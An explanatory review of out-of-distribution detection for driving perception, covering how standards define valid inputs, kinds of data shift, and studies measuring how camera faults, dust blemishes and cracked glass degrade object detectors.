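# Out-of-distribution detection in driving perception: sensor faults, noise and adversarial images

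## From light to decision: what counts as a valid input

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is a family of methods for recognising inputs that differ from a machine-learning model's training data. In automated driving, engineers apply it mostly to perception, the part of the system that turns sensor data into a description of the road. The sensors are usually cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The system interprets their data with deep neural networks, which are programs with millions of numbers that developers set by training on labelled examples.

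Such a network tends to do well on images that resemble its training examples. Its performance on other images is hard to predict, but it returns an answer either way. Many classifiers attach a confidence value, the softmax score, to each answer, but this is little help with strange images. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) point out in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, an analysis from the car supplier Bosch, that softmax scores assume a fixed list of classes. A classifier trained on forty kinds of traffic sign divides all of its confidence among those forty, even if the image shows a cow.

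An image can be unfamiliar to a perception network because it shows a sign from another country, an ordinary sign seen through a cracked lens, or a sign with a pattern glued to it that misleads the network. Whether one detector should catch all three depends on what counts as a valid input, and the people who write standards define that somewhat differently from the people who build detectors.

### The path of one frame

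Light from the street passes through the windscreen, then a lens that focuses it on the image sensor, a chip with a grid of often a few million light-sensitive cells. Each cell collects electric charge in proportion to the light that reaches it during the exposure. The chip's electronics turn the charges into numbers, typically row by row. In most colour cameras, each cell sits under a filter for one colour, so the raw output has only one colour value per pixel. An image signal processor estimates the missing values from neighbouring cells, corrects the colours, suppresses noise and compresses the range of brightness. Software timestamps the frame, resizes it and normalises it, shifting and scaling the pixel values to the range used to train the network.

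The network then finds objects in the image. *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (Wörmann, Bogdoll and colleagues, 2022) describes the two common designs. A one-stage detector generally divides the image into a grid and predicts, for each grid box, the probability of each class of object and where the object's edges lie. A two-stage detector picks out promising regions and then classifies them, which is slower but usually more accurate. Other software links the detections over successive frames and combines them with lidar and radar data. A planner uses the result to work out a path and a speed, and low-level controllers steer and brake. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025), a review from the University of York, summarises this chain as sense, understand, decide and act.

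Faults can occur at every step before the image reaches the network. The glass can crack, fog up or freeze over. The mounting can loosen, so vibration blurs the image. Cells on the sensor chip can die, and the whole chip ages. The image processor can apply the wrong correction, and the software can deliver a frame twice, late or not at all. Some software faults are simple mistakes. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a module that calculates the outside temperature in Celsius for a system that expects Fahrenheit.

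The network always receives an array of numbers, with no label to distinguish a scratch on the lens from a wire fence in the street, so a hardware fault can become a machine learning problem.

### Road conditions and pixels

No automated vehicle on sale has to work on every road in all weather. Developers state the conditions in which each vehicle should work, called its operational design domain (ODD). The car industry usually takes its definition of the ODD from SAE J3016, a document by the engineering society SAE International that sorts driving automation into levels from 0 (none) to 5 (full automation everywhere). In the 2021 wording, which Abrecht and colleagues quote, the ODD covers the operating conditions for which a driving system or one of its features is specifically designed, including "environmental, geographical, and time-of-day restrictions" and the presence or absence of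 certain traffic or road characteristics. A motorway pilot might have an ODD of divided highways without snow, at speeds up to 130 km/h, with no conditions on the pixels in its camera images.

Abrecht and colleagues express this difference with two distributions. The ODD distribution describes properties of the world, W: weather, road features, kinds of traffic participant, and how often each occurs. The sensor data distribution, p(x, y | W), describes what one sensor delivers, together with the correct labels. Here x is the input (pixels for a camera, a point cloud for a lidar) and y is the label. The camera and lidar on one car share an ODD distribution, but their sensor data distributions have almost nothing in common.

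Pixels change when new things appear in the world, such as the electric scooters mentioned by the Bosch engineers, which many older datasets lack and which a detector would generally classify as pedestrians. An aging sensor, a different camera model or a new version of the post-processing can also change the pixels, even if the scene is the same. An image of a sunny street at noon can therefore be unlike anything in the training set, even though the street is well within the ODD.

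Abrecht and colleagues think developers cannot close this gap by specifying the pixels too, because the number of combinations at that level is practically infinite. A two-megapixel colour frame with 256 levels per colour, for example, has 256 to the power of six million possible forms. So developers describe the ODD in coarse terms, record data under the conditions described, and rely on the recordings to represent the details that the description omits. The recordings never cover the ODD completely, and they cover rare events least well.

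A safety argument therefore also needs the notion of a valid input domain, which is the sensor data for which the developers claim that perception is safe. This domain depends on both the ODD and the state of the sensors, though some definitions include the state of the sensors in the ODD. In ISO 21448 (International Organization for Standardization [ISO], 2022), a note to the definition of the ODD includes conditions of the driving system, such as "perception sensing capabilities". Hodge and colleagues likewise define the ODD by describing both the environment and the system. Under these definitions, a parked car leaves its ODD if a sensor's lens cracks. ISO 21448 does not seem to follow this usage throughout, however, since its entry on fallback manoeuvres lists "an ODD exit" and "a sensor blocked by ice" as separate reasons for the driver to respond. It is less confusing to use "ODD" only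 for road, weather, traffic and time, and "valid input domain" wherever the health of the sensor matters.

### Faults, and weaknesses of a system without faults

The car industry divides perception failures between two standards. ISO 26262 covers functional safety, the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. Examples of such malfunctions are failing memory in the camera and a programming error in the image processor. The standard is based on the assumption that the function would be safe if all its parts worked as intended.

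That assumption fails for a neural network, which can overlook a pedestrian even when every part works as built. ISO 21448 covers this case under the name "safety of the intended functionality". It addresses functional insufficiencies, which are either gaps in the specification or limits of technical performance. ISO gives the example of an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on a highway, although nothing in the car is broken. The standard calls the circumstance that leads to the confusion a triggering condition. It activates an existing weakness, causing the component to produce a wrong output that may lead to dangerous behaviour.

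An input unlike the training data may lead to a wrong driving decision, but it doesn't always. Abrecht and colleagues describe a hypothetical road sign that requires drivers to stop and is absent from the training data. If the network fails to recognise the sign, the vehicle drives on. If the network mistakes it for another sign that also requires a stop, the vehicle still stops despite the error.

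ISO acknowledges that the boundary between the two standards is not sharp, since a functional insufficiency could be read as a systematic fault, although the countermeasures differ. Optics are especially hard to classify. Glass is not electronic, and ISO lists the optical properties of the windscreen, along with a sensor's location and mounting, as factors that can be relevant to ISO 21448. The vehicle can react the same way to a failure and to a detected functional insufficiency. Under ISO's definition of fallback, the driver or the system responds to either one by continuing the driving task or bringing the vehicle to a state of minimal risk.

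ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats, and its overview of neighbouring standards assigns attacks on a vehicle's security vulnerabilities to ISO/SAE 21434. Abrecht and colleagues work within the scheme of ISO 21448, yet their opening example of a triggering condition is an adversarial patch, a printed pattern designed to make a network err. The choice is defensible because someone who sticks a patch on a stop sign has not broken into the car's computer, and the patch exploits the network's brittleness under small changes to the input, which rain or sensor noise can also expose.

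ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, adapts ISO 26262 to malfunctions of AI components and extends ISO 21448 to their functional insufficiencies. It adds a causal model of how those insufficiencies arise, a method for deriving safety requirements from that model, and guidance on data, testing and monitoring in operation. One clause covers refining the definition of the "input space", which is close to the valid input domain. ISO's 2024 draft also had annex sections on out-of-distribution data and distributional shift. ISO marked ISO 21448 for revision in October 2025 and ISO/PAS 8800 in February 2026, so both may change.

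### Two kinds of shift

Machine-learning researchers start from the data and mostly do not ask whether a part is broken. Let x again be an image and y its correct label. The probability p(x) describes how often each image occurs, and p(y|x) describes which label is correct for a given image. Hodge and colleagues use both to define how the data in operation can differ from the training data.

In a covariate shift, p(x) changes while p(y|x) stays constant. One example is a vision model trained on daytime images that then has to work at night. The night images are darker and have less contrast, but the correct label for a stop sign is the same.

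Semantic shifts concern the labels. Hodge and colleagues distinguish label shift, where p(y) changes while p(x|y) stays the same, from concept shift, where p(x) stays the same but p(y|x) changes because someone has redefined a label. Label shift includes harmless cases, such as a town where stop signs are more common than in the training data. For OOD detection, the important case is a class with p(y) = 0 in training and p(y) > 0 on the road. From here on, "semantic shift" means that the input contains a kind of object that was absent from training.

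The term's meaning varies across the literature. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) uses "novelty" for new classes and reserves "semantic shift" for known classes that look unusual or appear in unusual situations, such as pedestrians in winter coats for a network trained in summer, or a truck lying on its side.

The formulas fit some sensor faults but not others. A scratched lens produces a clear covariate shift, as long as enough of the sign remains visible for the label to make sense. Under extreme noise the label stops making sense, because no rule can recover it from the image. A frozen frame does not fit the formulas at all. Each picture is ordinary, so p(x) hardly changes, but the picture no longer matches the road at that moment. If y stands for what is in the picture, nothing has shifted. If y stands for what is in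 front of the car, p(y|x) has changed, and by the formula the fault looks like a concept shift, though nobody has redefined a label.

### The York map

Hodge and colleagues also use nested regions to relate the ODD to what a network has learned. The largest region, W, contains all the data that the system could encounter. (In the Bosch notation, W instead stands for properties of the world.) W contains C, the ODD, and C contains M, the part of the ODD that the model covers. M is smaller than C because no training set covers everything. M also has holes, labelled B, where the model errs because of its structure or training.

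For a traffic-sign detector built for the European market, a Chinese traffic sign lies outside C, while a rare European sign that appears in only a few training images lies inside C but outside M. If the developers tune the training settings for the highest overall score on the training data, the resulting model may happen not to learn one particular sign. That sign lies in one of the holes, B, even though the training data contained it.

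The map shows that an input is "out of distribution" only relative to something, such as the model or the ODD. Hodge and colleagues describe the rare sign and the unlearned sign as OOD with respect to the model, though both are inside the ODD. The Chinese sign is OOD with respect to the ODD. A level 5 vehicle has an unlimited ODD, so C and W coincide and nothing can be OOD with respect to the ODD.

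Whether a picture from a damaged camera belongs in C depends on how C is defined. If C describes only roads, weather and traffic, then a European stop sign behind cracked glass is in C but outside M, like the rare signs. If C also includes a working camera, as the York definition of the ODD suggests, the same picture is outside C, like the Chinese sign. The choice matters because more training data is a sensible remedy for a gap between C and M, whereas the vehicle needs to notice and react to an input outside C.

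### Is a broken sensor a matter for OOD detection?

Hodge and colleagues list system faults in hardware or software first among the causes of covariate shift, with blurred camera images and vibrating mounts as examples. They then list rain or fog beyond what the designers anticipated, sampling bias in the data, and use in another domain, such as driving a car built for American roads in Britain. On this view, a detector of covariate shift should react to a failing camera just as it reacts to unexpected fog.

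Yatbaz, Dianati and Woodman draw the line elsewhere. Their University of Warwick survey, *Introspection of DNN-based Perception Functions in Automated Driving Systems*, covers what they call introspection, methods that monitor a perception network during driving and try to detect its errors. They argue that these errors differ fundamentally from traditional faults. Perception can fail because training included nothing similar to the current input, while sensor faults come from a hardware malfunction or from external conditions such as weather. Introspection therefore deals with the network's errors and leaves sensor faults to ordinary fault detection.

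Ferreira and colleagues take an intermediate position. They list sensor failures, including shifted pixels and random noise, as one source of covariate shift. They refer the reader to specific methods for identifying sensor faults, and to remedies that have little to do with neural networks, either retuning the sensor's parameters or switching to a backup. They also observe that traditional signal processing is good at detecting sensor defects and changes in light or weather, but poor at detecting new classes of object.

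The two camps disagree less than it seems because they classify inputs differently, Yatbaz and colleagues by cause and Hodge and colleagues by effect on the data. A detector that receives only the image has access only to the effect, so it will react to some sensor faults whatever its designers intended. The Warwick survey itself lists "malformed input" among the sources of perception error. The right response, however, depends on the cause. Fog calls for lower speed, a cracked lens for repair, and an unknown sign perhaps only for caution and a saved recording. An unfamiliarity score alone does not distinguish these cases, which is a good reason to keep dedicated sensor diagnosis but not a reason to hide sensor faults from the OOD detector.

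### Three meanings and one stop sign

An OOD detector scores how unfamiliar each input is compared with a reference set, usually the training data. If the score passes a threshold the developers chose, the detector flags the input. An OOD detector is one kind of runtime monitor, a check that runs while the vehicle drives and can reject an input or an output. In Yatbaz and colleagues' scheme, an alert can hand control back to the human in a level 3 vehicle and start a minimum-risk manoeuvre in a level 4 vehicle, which cannot rely on a human to take over.

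What the flag is supposed to mean is less settled. At least three readings of "out of distribution" are in use:

- *Unlike the training data.* This is the literal reading, and the one that Yatbaz and colleagues have in mind when they equate OOD input with novel input.
- *Outside the specified domain.* Hodge and colleagues give OOD detection the job of noticing when the system leaves its ODD. If the specification includes the health of the sensors, a defective camera counts.
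- *Beyond what the model handles correctly.* The holes in the York map belong here. Ferreira and colleagues go furthest in this direction and want to judge monitors by whether they catch wrong predictions, since not all unfamiliar data is dangerous and not all familiar data is safe.

An example shows how much these can differ. A car drives at 50 km/h towards a stop sign on a dry city street in daylight, which is inside its ODD. Its specification requires an undamaged lens, a new frame thirty times a second, and noise below a stated limit. The network learned from daylight images recorded by fault-free cameras. The example compares five versions of the front camera's image of the sign.

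In the healthy image, the network finds the sign. In the second version, a crack runs across the lens but leaves the sign legible, and the network still finds it. In the third, the camera software has frozen and keeps delivering a frame from two seconds ago. That frame shows the sign 60 metres away, but the car has covered 28 metres since then, so the true distance is 32 metres. In the fourth, heavy noise covers the whole image and the network misses the sign. In the fifth, the camera works perfectly, but somebody has stuck an adversarial patch on the sign and the network misses it. Abrecht and colleagues describe this last case.

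| Version | Unlike the training data? | Outside the specified domain? | Beyond what the network handles correctly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy image | No | No | No |
| Cracked lens | Yes | Yes | No |
| Frozen frame | No | Yes | No for the picture, yes for the road |
| Heavy noise | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Adversarial patch | Only slightly | No | Yes |

The three readings agree on the healthy image and on heavy noise. Of the cases where they differ, the frozen frame is the oddest. The network's answer is correct for the image, and a detector that scores single images has nothing to detect. But the planner assumes the car has 60 metres in which to stop, which requires a deceleration of about 1.6 m/s², when it has only 32 metres left and needs about 3 m/s². The car travels another 14 metres for every further second the frame stays frozen.

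Several entries depend on the example's assumptions. If the developers added pictures from cracked lenses to the training set, the cracked-lens image would resemble the training data, but the specification would still forbid a cracked lens. A healthy sensor also produces noise in dim light, so someone has to decide how much noise to allow. The developers could write into the specification that nobody may tamper with road signs, which would put the patched sign outside the domain but give the car no way to detect the tampering. Even the healthy image could fall into one of the holes in the York map, and the car would then misread it even though it resembles the training data and meets the specification.

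The choice of meaning also affects a detector's test results. Flagging the cracked lens is correct under the first two meanings but a false alarm under the last, because the network had found the sign. Hodge and colleagues recommend that developers set measurable targets for OOD detection, such as a false positive rate of X% at a true positive rate of Y%. Choosing X and Y requires first deciding which of the five stop signs count as positives.

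## Camera hardware failures and what they do to object detectors

The specification in the stop-sign example required an undamaged lens. That rule would take cars off the road for scratches that make no difference to the network. A better rule needs measurements of how much each kind of damage affects the network. In *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications*, Ceccarelli and Secci (2020) examined a car's front camera part by part to identify possible failures. They simulated most of these failures and ran six object detectors and a simulated self-driving car on the altered images.

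Ceccarelli and Secci identified the failures using failure mode and effects analysis, a standard method in reliability engineering. Engineers list the ways each component can fail, trace the causes and effects, and rank the failures by risk, which combines probability and severity. Ceccarelli and Secci left out the ranking because they had no reference data for credible ratings. Their experiments measure severity, but not how often each failure happens in real cars.

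### Twenty-six failure modes

They divide the camera into the lens, the body, the Bayer filter (the mosaic of colour filters over the chip's cells), the image sensor and the image signal processor. The table summarises their list of failures.

| Part | Failure | Cause | Effect on the image | Known mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lens | Wrong brightness | Shutter, diaphragm or iris breaks | Too dark or too bright, up to all black or all white | Software corrects mild cases; extreme ones are easy to detect but not to repair |
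| Lens | Blur | Lens out of focus | Soft picture | Deblurring algorithms |
| Lens | Broken vibration reduction | Stabiliser fails | Like blur | Like blur |
| Lens | Broken lens | Jolts or flying gravel | A line or a more complicated pattern | Software may detect it but can hardly restore the picture |
| Lens | Dirt | Dust and grime, outside or inside | Smudges | Cleaning; software removes some of it |
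| Lens | Flare | Sun or lamps reflect inside the lens | Coloured spots along a line | Partial removal in software |
| Lens | Rain | Drops on the outer glass | Small spots | Like dirt |
| Lens, body | Condensation | Sharp drop in temperature | Halos, or no image | Housings that prevent it |
| Lens, body | Ice | Frost | Covered view, or no image | Lens heaters |
| Lens, body | Heat | Lubricant of moving parts evaporates | Varies | Ruggedised cameras |
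| Lens, body | Sand | Corrosion, jammed focus | Like dirt, or varies | Sealed casing |
| Lens, body | Salt water | Corrosion | Varies | Anti-corrosion treatment |
| Lens, body | Water | Leak into the electronics | Usually no image | Sealed casing |
| Lens, body | Wind | Small external damage lets in foreign matter | Shifted or cut picture | Sturdy casing; very rare in cars |
| Body | Electrical overload | Overheated conductors | Usually no image | Reliable control circuits |
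| Bayer filter | Filter failure | Defective filter | Wrong colours | Prevention only |
| Image sensor | Banding | Fault in the chip | Parallel stripes, clearest in dark areas | Dithering |
| Image sensor | Bright lines | Laser light from a lidar | Bright lines | Rare with current technology |
| Image sensor | Dead pixels | Single cells stop working | Black dots | Correction circuits on the chip |
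| Image sensor | Spots | Dust on the chip | Round shadows | Removal in software |
| Image processor | No action | Processor stops responding | No image | Easy to detect, impossible to repair |
| Image processor | No demosaicing | Missing colour values stay missing | Coarse, greenish mosaic | Hard to repair |
| Image processor | No correction of chromatic aberration | The lens bends each colour differently, and the processor does not compensate | Coloured fringes, slight blur | Correction in other software |
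| Image processor | No distortion correction | Wide-angle lens | Bulging picture | Correction in other software |
| Image processor | No noise reduction | Processing error | Grain | Many tools |
| Image processor | No sharpening | Processing error | Soft edges | Many tools |

The mosaic looks greenish because every block of four cells has two green filters, one red and one blue.

Some of these, such as rain and flare, are not sensor faults in the strict sense because they can occur without a defect. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue from the Polytechnic of Milan that also covers lidar and radar, therefore sorts failures by root cause. It assigns hardware, calibration and software faults to ISO 26262 and treats environmental interference as a triggering condition under ISO 21448.

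An out-of-focus lens and a broken stabiliser produce such similar images that Ceccarelli and Secci simulate both with the same pictures. They do the same for dirt on the lens and dust on the image sensor. Wiping the lens may remove dirt from the outer glass, but it can't reach dust on the sensor.

They found some mitigation for almost every failure, but no coordinated approach to the whole set. The mitigations they cite come from many different sources, including a 1948 patent for a lens heater.

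### How they simulated the failures

Ceccarelli and Secci simulated the camera failures in these tests with a Python library they wrote to alter existing photographs. They applied it to KITTI, a public collection of street scenes from Karlsruhe. For scratches, dirt, rain, ice and condensation, the library lays a picture of the damage over the photograph. For dead pixels, it sets scattered pixels to black, and for blur, it averages each pixel with its neighbours in squares of up to 25 by 25 pixels.

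This gave 130 configurations, including 36 kinds of dirt, 25 levels of blur, 16 broken lenses and 10 levels of brightness. They left out failures that produce no image, failures without a single definite effect, and two that they considered very rare in cars. They also left out lens distortion, because KITTI's cameras have no wide-angle lenses.

Four of the six detectors use one camera: FastBox, SqueezeDet, SqueezeDet+ and a SqueezeDet variant built on the ResNet50 network. The other two, DSGN and Disp R-CNN, are stereo detectors, which compare images from two parallel cameras to estimate depth. Ceccarelli and Secci retrained the single-camera detectors and tested them on 480 images. They tested the stereo detectors as published, using 500 image pairs, and damaged only one image in each pair.

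The score is average precision (AP) for cars. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real cars that the detector finds. AP is the mean precision at 40 evenly spaced levels of recall, so a perfect detector reaches 100%. A detection counts as correct only if its box overlaps the true box by at least 70%.

### Which failures hurt

On clean images, the single-camera detectors scored between 86% and 89%.

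| Simulated failure | AP of the four single-camera detectors |
|---|---|
| Up to 500 dead pixels, or black lines | At most 4 points lost |
| Banding | At most 4 points lost |
| Dirt | 84–88% on average, 74% at worst |
| Broken lens | 82–87% on average, 60% at worst |
| Rain | 67–74% on average, 21% at worst |
| Flare | 27 to 32 points lost |
| Blur over 10 by 10 pixels | Below 60% |
| Mild chromatic aberration | 23–56% |
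| Strong chromatic aberration with blur | 1–14% |
| No colour | Below 10% |

How bad an image looks to a person was a poor guide to how much it hurt the detectors. Ceccarelli and Secci note that people can still recognise the cars at the blur level in the table, but no detector scored above 60%. People also read black-and-white photographs easily, but these networks, none of which had trained on altered colours, almost stopped working on them. Obvious scratches and dirt often lowered scores by only a few points.

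The study did not test human viewers, so its comparison with human eyesight is informal. Still, the comparison fits what camera designers have found. *Soft Prototyping Camera Designs for Car Detection* (2019) reports that the best camera design for detecting cars does not follow the quality measures of consumer photography. According to *Impact of ISP Tuning on Object Detection*, engineers generally tune image signal processors for human perception. A plausible explanation is that a scratch leaves most of the picture intact, whereas blur and colour fringes alter every edge.

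The library doubles the height and width of the image to simulate missing demosaicing. Most detectors then scored 0% and DSGN crashed, but the image size may have caused these failures more than the colours did. Disp R-CNN also crashed on the colourless images.

The stereo detectors withstood flare and rain better, probably because the second camera still had a clean view. But they depend on matching the two images. With mild chromatic aberration in one image, DSGN's score for locating cars in 3D fell from 71% to 1%, and Disp R-CNN's fell from 58% to 2%.

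Very small differences mean little in this experiment. For example, a light blur raised DSGN's ordinary score by two points, and the paper attributes such gains to fluctuation. It makes a partial exception for Disp R-CNN, whose three-dimensional score rose by five points when a black line ran down the middle of the image.

### The same failures at the wheel

Ceccarelli and Secci injected 17 of the configurations into CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, because a detector's score on single photographs does not show whether a car would crash. At each step, the driving agent, published in 2019, received the car's speed and one camera image of 384 by 160 pixels. It marked five trajectory points on the image, and a low-level controller converted them into steering, throttle and braking. They ran each configuration 150 times in a small town with 50 vehicles and 30 pedestrians, in three kinds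 of weather. A run succeeded if the car reached its destination in time without a collision.

The agent had 4 collisions in 150 runs with clean images, 5 with one dead pixel and 6 with banding. It did worst with a black image, blur, noise, condensation or a broken lens. It had trained on blurred and noisy images, but this evidently did not protect it at the levels tested. Some runs succeeded even with a black image, because a car that drives straight without usable images can still reach a destination directly ahead if nothing is in the way.

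Most collisions happened in turns. Even when the image was too damaged for the agent to plan a turn, it could often still avoid the vehicle in front. Sometimes it stopped for another vehicle and never started again, which counts as a failed run without a collision. Ranking the camera failures by collisions therefore gives a different order from ranking them by successful runs.

The broken lens is the clearest sign that severity depends on the task. The detectors tolerated most scratches, but the one used in the simulator was among the agent's worst failures. The paper is inconsistent about 200 dead pixels. It calls the agent robust against them in one passage, but elsewhere cites the collisions under this failure as evidence that small visual defects affect driving. The image is so small that 200 pixels are 0.3% of the total, so a limit on dead pixels should be a share of the image rather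 than a count.

### Newer cameras and networks

Ceccarelli and Secci's journal version went online in March 2022, but the detectors in it date from 2017 to 2020. The detectors' scores can't be used to predict how well a current network would detect objects when a camera fails.

*VALISENS* (Wan, Keen and colleagues, 2025) repeats a small part of the test with real damage and a recent detector from the YOLO family of fast one-stage designs. It compares a clear lens, a broken lens and a lens partly covered by a leaf on a public test road in Germany. Mean average precision (mAP), the average of AP over all object classes, was 0.65 with the clear lens, 0.54 with the broken one and 0.28 with the leaf. The exact gaps are uncertain because each condition had only 50 to 60 samples, but the order agrees with the older results, in which a covered view was generally worse than a scratch.

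Wan and colleagues also repeatedly heated and cooled cameras, following a German car-industry standard for accelerated aging, and found no significant loss of sharpness or calibration. They focused instead on faults such as dirt, ice, fogging and permanent chip defects, and trained a classifier to identify the fault from the raw image. Their chosen version was 96.7% accurate in an offline test.

Repeating such tests more widely is now easier because Possenti and colleagues have published a toolkit with 41 routines for simulating camera faults, each at four severity levels. It labels every altered frame with the fault and its severity. Their own examples are qualitative.

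### How much dust is too much?

Most failures in the catalogue vary in severity, so the valid input domain needs a limit for each one. Camera manufacturers have to set such a limit before the car is built, because a dust particle trapped on the image sensor during assembly leaves a dark spot, called a blemish, in every picture. The limit should keep the factory from shipping bad cameras without making it scrap good ones. *Impact of Blemish Artefacts on Object Detection Models in Autonomous Driving* (Augustine, Schwab and colleagues, 2024), a study by the supplier Valeo and a university in Ingolstadt, derives a limit from the performance of an object detector.

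Light reaches each cell of the chip as a cone, and a particle blocks part of it. The shadow is therefore soft at the edges. The authors model the share of light lost at pixel (x, y) as

f(x, y) = Q · exp(−[((x − x₀)² + (y − y₀)²) / 2]^P)

Here (x₀, y₀) is the centre of the blemish, Q is the loss at the centre, and P controls how abruptly the shadow ends. P = 1 gives an ordinary bell curve (the paper has P = 0, apparently an error), and a large P gives a sharp edge. The model agreed statistically with the brightness profile of one real blemish, which is weak evidence for it.

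They trained YOLOv5m, a detector from 2020, on clean street images only, so it could not learn to ignore blemishes. Even without blemishes, it missed 31% of the cars in the test set. They then placed a blemish on every object and varied its diameter from 5 to 50 pixels and its central darkening from 10% to 90%. Blemishes of up to 10 pixels made no noticeable difference. The darkest blemishes raised the share of missed objects by up to 12.8 percentage points.

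Setting a tolerance from these curves requires choosing a measure and an acceptable change in it. Augustine and colleagues use 1% as an example. For missed objects, the critical blemish is then 20 pixels wide with 10% darkening; for mAP, it is the same width with 30% darkening. For the largest quarter of objects, those covering more than 2,947 pixels, even blemishes 50 pixels wide with 90% darkening changed neither measure by more than 1%. A camera could therefore be good enough to detect the car directly ahead but not distant pedestrians.

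A blemish on every object is very unlikely. Dark blemishes scattered at random over 1% of the image raised the share of missed objects by only 0.4 to 1.2 percentage points. But placing blemishes at random in separate frames understates one risk. A real particle stays in place, so when one car follows another at a steady distance, the same blemish could cover the image of the car ahead for minutes.

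The tolerance is also specific to one network. Augustine and colleagues expect commercial detectors to handle minor defects better than theirs, which would allow a looser limit. A software update that replaces the network could loosen or tighten the limit even with the same camera, so developers would have to measure it again.

### Two tolerable defects at once

A camera can have several defects at once. In *Analysis of Automotive Camera Sensor Noise Factors and Impact on Object Detection*, Li, Chan and colleagues (2022) count 30 noise factors for automotive cameras, where "noise" means anything that degrades the sensor's data, not only random grain. They modelled two factors that are always present and independent of each other, obstruction of the view and distortion by the windscreen, and tested neural networks on camera images with each factor alone and with both. The combined loss in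 performance was not simply the sum of the two separate losses.

A camera can therefore pass a separate test for every defect and still produce images outside the valid input domain. Developers can build in a margin or test combinations, but 30 factors make 435 pairs, even at a single severity each. It would make sense to start with the pairs that occur together most often, but identifying them requires the frequency data that Ceccarelli and Secci could not find. *Report on noise factor analysis* (2026), from the British industry association TechWorks, describes new laboratory methods for testing noise factors.

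## Cracked glass in front of the camera

Ceccarelli and Secci imitated a broken lens by overlaying one of 16 pictures of damage on each photograph. Prabhakar, Girnar and Kusari, of the University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute, instead built a simulator that produces a new crack every time. Their paper, *Fractured Glass, Failing Cameras* (proceedings of the AAAI artificial intelligence conference, 2026), calls the cracked images "adversarial samples", a term many researchers reserve for inputs designed to fool a network.

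### A hammer and a windscreen

The extended version of *Generating camera failures as a class of physics-based adversarial examples* (2024) describes in detail the two experiments with real glass that motivated the simulator. In the indoor experiment, the researchers hit sheets of tempered glass with a small hammer, clamped them in front of a camera and photographed a stationary vehicle. Even minor scratches showed up in the pictures, and a heavy crack pattern with several break points blurred almost the whole frame.

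Outdoors, they put a small camera on a dashboard behind a coin-sized crack in the windscreen and filmed a moving car and a person walking. They ran the video through YOLOv8, an object detector released in 2023. It missed the car in most frames and once drew two boxes around it. Almost every frame contained a false positive, an object reported where there was none. YOLOv8 detected the person only intermittently and sometimes labelled them as a surfboard.

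Prabhakar and colleagues also mention a frame in which the crack seemed to raise the network's confidence in a car from 0.75 to 0.92, perhaps by adding a clear edge. But in the caption they call the detection in that frame a false positive, so the 0.92 may be the network's confidence in a car that was not there.

The video involved one crack, and the paper gives no error rates for cracked or intact glass, so it shows that a small crack can ruin detection but not how often this happens. The effect depends heavily on the camera's distance from the glass. A crack 2 cm wide spans about 23 degrees of the view for a camera 5 cm away, but less than 2 degrees for a driver 70 cm away.

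### From an impact to a picture

Prabhakar and colleagues simulated cracked glass because they found only 65 suitable pictures of it online. An existing fracture simulator, ArcSim, needed about 20 hours for a high-resolution result, while their own simulator takes about 1.6 seconds.

The simulated pane is a flat sheet of 10,000 random points, connected into a mesh of triangles. The program picks a random impact point and direction and applies a force of 500 units. The glass breaks if the stress at that point exceeds the material's critical stress divided by a safety factor. Stress then spreads to each neighbouring point j:

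σⱼ = σᵥ · cos θⱼ

Here σᵥ is the stress at the impact point and θⱼ is the angle between the direction of the impact and the line to point j. A neighbour straight ahead receives the full stress, and one 60 degrees to the side receives half. Beyond 90 degrees the stress is negative. The program adds up the positive and negative stresses separately, picks the group with the larger total, and extends the crack along the edge with the most stress in that group. It repeats this from the new point until the stress reaches a threshold of 300 units. It then computes a minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of edges that connects all the stressed points, and combines it with the path of the stress to form the crack pattern.

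The next step, physically based rendering, calculates how light behaves at the crack. The program treats each piece of the crack as a tiny mirror whose brightness depends on its angle to the light. When the camera focuses on the road, the glass is too close to be in focus, so the program blurs the crack and lays it over a sharp street scene as a translucent pattern. It can also blur the street and keep the crack sharp.

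This procedure produces plausible shapes quickly, but it simplifies the physics. The force has no physical unit, and the rendering formula covers only reflected light. A camera behind a windscreen mostly receives light that has passed through the glass, and a crack bends that light.

### What the cracks did to the detectors

Prabhakar and colleagues made 10,000 simulated crack images. For comparison, they expanded their 65 online pictures to another 10,000 by shifting, flipping and cropping them. They laid both sets over three collections of photographs and used a different pretrained detector for each:

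- KITTI, with YOLOv8.
- BDD100K, a large driving dataset, with PVTv2, a detector based on the transformer architecture.
- MS-COCO, a general collection of everyday scenes, with the two-stage detector Faster R-CNN.

A crack affects only part of an image, so the evaluation includes only objects in the cracked region. The table gives average precision (AP) for the driving datasets. A detection counts as correct if its box overlaps the true box by at least 50%.

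| Dataset and class | Clean | Real cracks (online pictures) | Simulated cracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, pedestrian | 25.6% | 69.7% | 17.8% |
| KITTI, truck | 12.4% | 3.6% | 3.8% |
| KITTI, car | 59.0% | 50.7% | 57.7% |
| BDD100K, pedestrian | 66.5% | 54.3% | 26.0% |
| BDD100K, truck | 62.0% | 52.8% | 52.0% |
| BDD100K, car | 80.4% | 70.1% | 56.8% |

Most scores fell, but the score for pedestrians in KITTI nearly tripled under real cracks. Prabhakar and colleagues attribute this to edges in the crack that raise the network's confidence. The increase may instead come from the scoring.

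The paper does not rule out that the clean score covers all pedestrians and the cracked score only those behind a crack, so the two scores may be calculated on different sets of pedestrians. The 2024 version also tested cracks from a neural network trained to imitate the simulator. Under those cracks, the AP for trucks was exactly 33.33% at three different overlap thresholds, which adds to the doubt because it would be expected if very few trucks lay behind the cracks.

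The MS-COCO results are harder to believe. The AP for people was 0.035% on clean images, although a working Faster R-CNN finds most of the people in such photographs. The evaluation almost certainly contains an error, so the drop to 0.024% under cracks is weak evidence that cracks impair detection.

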